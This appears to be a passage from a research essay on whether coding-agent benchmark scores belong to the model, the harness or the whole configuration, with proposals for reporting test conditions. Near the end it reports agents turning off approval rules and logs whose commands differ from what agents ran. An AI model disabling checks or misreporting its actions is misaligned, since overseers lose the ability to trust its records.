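They also borrow an argument from control theory. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating in response. A more powerful heater without a thermostat would not. In an agent, the harness provides this feedback. It determines whether the model sees a failed test, and after how many steps. A better model may cause fewer failures, but it cannot respond to a failure that the harness doesn't show it.

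*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* supports this with its finding that each harness had its own typical way of failing, whichever of the two tested models it ran. OpenCode runs, for example, tended to idle or run out of time. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a buyer who knew only the model's name could have predicted its success fairly well but its cost very badly.

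In practice, though, developers use a test of one model-harness pair to help predict how others will perform, because they expect a strong model to remain fairly strong in a new harness. Attributing a result strictly to the pair tested would rule out this inference. Twenty models and twenty harnesses form 400 pairs, and testing one would provide no evidence about the other 399.

### Estimating the two abilities separately

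Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested whether this expectation can be made precise. They adapted item response theory, a method used to score exams such as the SAT, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, an agent's ability is the sum of one number for its model and another for its harness:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_h - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

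Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_h$ is the harness's ability, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$. With a model ability of 1.0, a harness ability of 0.5 and a task difficulty of 0.5, the agent succeeds with probability $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%. A harness with an ability of 1.1 would raise this to 83%.

Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to public results and then predicted the results of held-out pairs, each combining a model and a harness that had appeared in the data but never together. They measured how often the formula gave a higher probability of success to a task the agent solved than to one it failed. On SWE-bench Verified, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only task difficulty and 95% for a fit that included the held-out results. The figures for Terminal-Bench were similar.

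Estimates of 40 abilities may predict most of the results without testing all 400 pairs. But the formula has no interaction term, which seriously limits its use for deciding what a score should be attributed to. It can't represent the crossed results in which DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7 swapped places between harnesses. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which tested harnesses for software security, reports that a harness built for one model raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points and lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2. The formula can't represent this result either, because it uses the same value of $\theta_h$ for a harness whichever model runs in it.

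The 93% figure doesn't rule out such cases. The baseline shows that most of it comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so two models could swap ranks without changing it much. Ge and colleagues also warn that the separation may fail as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

### The case for the whole configuration

Zhu and Cai, who attribute results to the whole configured system, point out that people call an agent "better" for three reasons. It may choose its actions more competently, it may have access to more tools, or its operators may have better ways to authorise, check and reverse what it does. If a company connects its purchasing agent to a bank account, the agent can do more, including more harm, but its benchmark score stays the same because the model and the rest of the harness haven't changed.

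An agent's environment also affects ordinary benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs in which the model and harness were fixed, but the computing resources given to each container affected pass rates. They also cite data on 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to real projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The two figures cover different tasks and probably different mixes of agents, so the gap can't be assigned to one cause. One possible cause is that project maintainers can reject working code for its design, which a benchmark's hidden tests can't do.

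This position is impractical because an exact configuration may occur only once. An assistant that saves a note today starts tomorrow in a different state. If a result applied only to the exact notes, permissions and software versions in the test, nobody could use it to predict how the assistant will perform later.

A useful claim therefore needs to state the range of conditions it covers as well as the parts tested. A developer might report that a model and harness pair solves 60% of a company's routine bug reports for under $5 each, whatever project notes it is given, with no internet access. Here the pair, the budget and the network access are fixed, while the notes and the bugs vary, so the developer has to test several sets of notes to support the claim. Hardy and colleagues treat reliability the same way. A good fit between a model and a harness counts as signal if the aim is to rank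 pairs, but as error if the aim is to rank models.

### Whether better models will absorb the harness

Newer models have already made some parts of the harness unnecessary, such as Anthropic's context resets. If this continued until a model gave the same results in every harness, its name would again be enough to label a result.

The best evidence for this comes from machine-learning engineering, where an agent builds and trains models for competition-style tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared Malena, a plain coding agent, with four harnesses that add search procedures or teams of agents, giving all five the same models, hardware and time. With strong models, Malena matched or beat all four. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the four scored higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

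More elaborate setups did not help Malena either. On a set of 14 tasks, it reached medal standard in 55.7% of attempts, compared with 45.2% when the researchers encouraged it to delegate to subagents and 33.3% when three copies worked in parallel and could message each other.

But Malena is still a harness. It provides files, a command line and tools for managing background jobs, and it prompts the model to continue whenever the model stops. The largest effect in the study came from giving models direct access to files and commands instead of having them write a complete script in one reply. On these tasks, the elaborate additions are redundant for strong models, but those models benefit greatly from the basic loop.

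How much a harness helps also depends on the type of task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. When the task was to repair reported bugs, the advantage of a complex harness shrank as models improved. On larger and more open-ended work, such as generating a whole repository, mainly the stronger models benefited from the extra features. Two strong models gained 6 to 7 points when Hu and colleagues added tools, planning, subagents and similar features to a simple harness. Some additions, such as context compression, could reduce performance on this larger work.

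Zhang, Xu and colleagues answer the absorption argument by noting that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved. This is weak evidence against absorption, since Brilliantov and colleagues found that much of the complexity in their field was unnecessary. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a stronger, theoretical reply by showing that a model able to carry out every step of a harness's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. To absorb the procedure, a model might have to be larger or reason for longer.

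Models do sometimes absorb what a harness provides. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models that learned from harness-guided examples and then did as well or better without the harness. Putting it back could make them perform worse. On a legal task, the trained model had learned to weigh possible criminal charges against each other, and the harness disrupted this by supplying similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

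Other parts of a harness can't move into the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a task longer than the context window will always need some software to carry information forward. Spending limits and closed network connections are valuable because they work even when the model makes a mistake, so training the model to respect these restrictions can't replace them.

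### Models trained inside one harness

Training can also make a model more dependent on a particular harness. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in a harness called ZeroClaw and tested it in two others it had never used, where its scores rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points. A copy trained in all three harnesses gained 9.5 and 20.3 points in the same two. Much of the benefit of training therefore seems to depend on practice in the harness used for testing, although the second copy may also have learned from the greater variety.

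*Harness-S* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different training method. Its trained model kept its advantage in Claude Code and OpenClaw but scored lower there than in the original harness. Developers can reduce this dependence on the harness by training a model across many small harnesses with interchangeable parts, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes. A model trained in only one may learn strategies that don't work elsewhere.

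Absorption and specialisation can occur together. A model may learn to plan without a planning module while becoming used to one company's edit command. Harnesses would then look simpler, but it would be harder to tell how much of a score came from the model and how much from its familiarity with the harness. If a company sold both the model and the harness, the two would work well together, but its published scores would be a poor guide for a customer who wanted only the model.

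### Which unit for which purpose

A company that already has a harness should compare models inside it, on the company's own tasks. A company without one has to choose a model and a harness together, and it should compare the combinations on cost as well as success rate. Neither company needs to know a model's average ability across all harnesses, although that average can help them decide which models to test.

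Forecasters need a measure they can track for years. Suppose last year's model scores 30% in last year's harness and 40% in this year's, while this year's model scores 45% and 60%, respectively. The best available pair of model and harness rose from 30% to 60%, but changing only the model accounts for 15 or 20 points, depending on the harness. Someone who credits all 30 points to the model will expect too much from the next one if harnesses stop improving. A forecaster can hold the harness fixed to isolate the model's progress, or use the best pair at each date to track what users can get. A fixed harness may handicap newer models after a few years, so reporting both measures is safer.

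For a release, the right unit depends on what the developer gives up control of. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can build a new harness and remove the safeguards, so reviewers need an estimate of the model's ceiling. If it offers a hosted assistant with fixed tools and permissions, they also need tests of that configuration, and the approval should lapse when an important part changes. Reviewers often compare a score with a fixed danger threshold, so the score itself must be accurate. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a leaderboard could rank systems correctly and still be wrong about which had crossed the threshold.

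After an accident, several explanations can be correct at once. If the harm required both an open network and a reckless model, then either closing the network or using a more careful model would have prevented all of it. Causes like these can't be divided into shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. An investigator can still ask who controlled each part and what they could have foreseen. In the cyber tests, for instance, an outside partner built the misconfigured exercises and Anthropic trained the models. Zhu and Cai add that the people an agent affects may never have delegated anything to it, so they need their own way to complain and get a remedy.

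### Proposals for reporting a configuration

Readers can't tell what a capability result should be attributed to if the published result omits the test conditions. Gorinova and colleagues would require every leaderboard entry to list the model and the versions of the harness, environment and dataset. They also want at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

The Harness Card, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, is more detailed and has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for the full harness in their crossed experiment lists, for example, a context limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three attempts at a failed tool call. A card can show that two harnesses differ, but not how much the difference matters. To measure that, the researchers recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses.

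Zhang, Motaali and colleagues classify harnesses by who makes the decisions. At level L0, the harness makes every decision that matters. At L1 it does the mechanical work and leaves one important decision to the model, and at L2 the model makes all of them. A benchmark measures a model's skill at something only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}},$$

which means that the model makes every decision the benchmark claims to test. If the harness retries failed requests automatically, the score can't measure whether the model knows when to retry. The scoring also has to depend on whether the work is correct. If either condition fails, the result may still describe the system, but not the model's capability.

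Giving a model less help doesn't always make the measurement cleaner. On the trade-records benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of the records at L1, but at L2, where it had to write out the full list itself, it submitted an empty one. Its score of zero reflected both poor judgement and trouble copying a long list. At L1, the models' only decision was whether to retry or skip after a fault, and they never skipped in 120 runs, so that decision couldn't distinguish between them.

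Gertler and colleagues propose the Harness Card, a portable specification with eight components. It records what the developer released, what may change, the configuration at the start and end of a run, and any important changes in between. They regard the similarly named HarnessCard of He and colleagues as its closest predecessor, but that format describes a harness only once, at publication.

The next table fills in a shortened version of their record for an invented result, "Model Q solves 62% of 200 software repairs". It adds the budget and the level of harness help, which come from the other proposals.

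| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harness and model | RepairKit 3.2 with Model Q, version 7, high reasoning effort |
| Orchestration and planning | One agent, which stops when it judges the repair complete |
| Context and memory | 200,000-token window with compaction; notes carry over between tasks |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, code search |
| Standing instructions | 40 lines on how to test a repair |
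| Sandbox | Container with no internet access |
| Permissions | Edits and commands run without approval; changes to the tests are blocked |
| Verification | Visible tests run after each edit; hidden tests decide the score |
| Runtime and budget | 50 steps and $4 per task, one attempt |
| Level of harness help | L1: the harness runs the tests, and the model chooses the repair |
| Parts that may change | The agent may edit its notes; the operator may change the limits |
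| Configuration at the start | As above, with no notes |
| Changes during the test | After task 80, the operator raised the limit to 100 steps |
| State at the end | 124 tasks solved: 44 of the first 80 and 80 of the last 120; 31 saved notes |

According to the record, the agent solved 55% of the tasks under the original limit and 67% under the higher limit, so the 62% describes neither condition. The increase could come from the extra steps, the growing collection of notes or easier tasks. It could also be chance, since the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. A company that installs RepairKit with no notes shouldn't count on 62%, and a researcher comparing Model Q with another model should rerun both with the same limit and no notes.

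A record is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. An agent that can turn off an approval rule may also be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which found that about 7% of the examined transcripts contained some commands that differed from what the agents had actually run. They want the record stored where the agent can't alter it and regularly checked against the actual configuration. Companies may refuse to reveal harness designs that they consider trade secrets, but leaderboards could refuse entries without a record, and large customers could require one before buying.

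### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. It treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Providers of general-purpose models have duties concerning the model, including evaluating it if it poses systemic risk, while the rules on high-risk uses apply to systems. An agent can therefore fall under both sets of rules, and one company may be responsible for the model and another for the system built on it. The two categories are not entirely separate, because the Act's criteria for systemic risk include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Gertler and colleagues note that, for high-risk systems, Article 11 and Annex IV require documentation of how the components fit together, how the provider tested them and which changes it planned in advance. Article 12 requires these systems to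 keep automatic logs. The Act does not prescribe a common record for harnesses, so a provider that changes the harness but keeps the model has no standard format for showing what changed.
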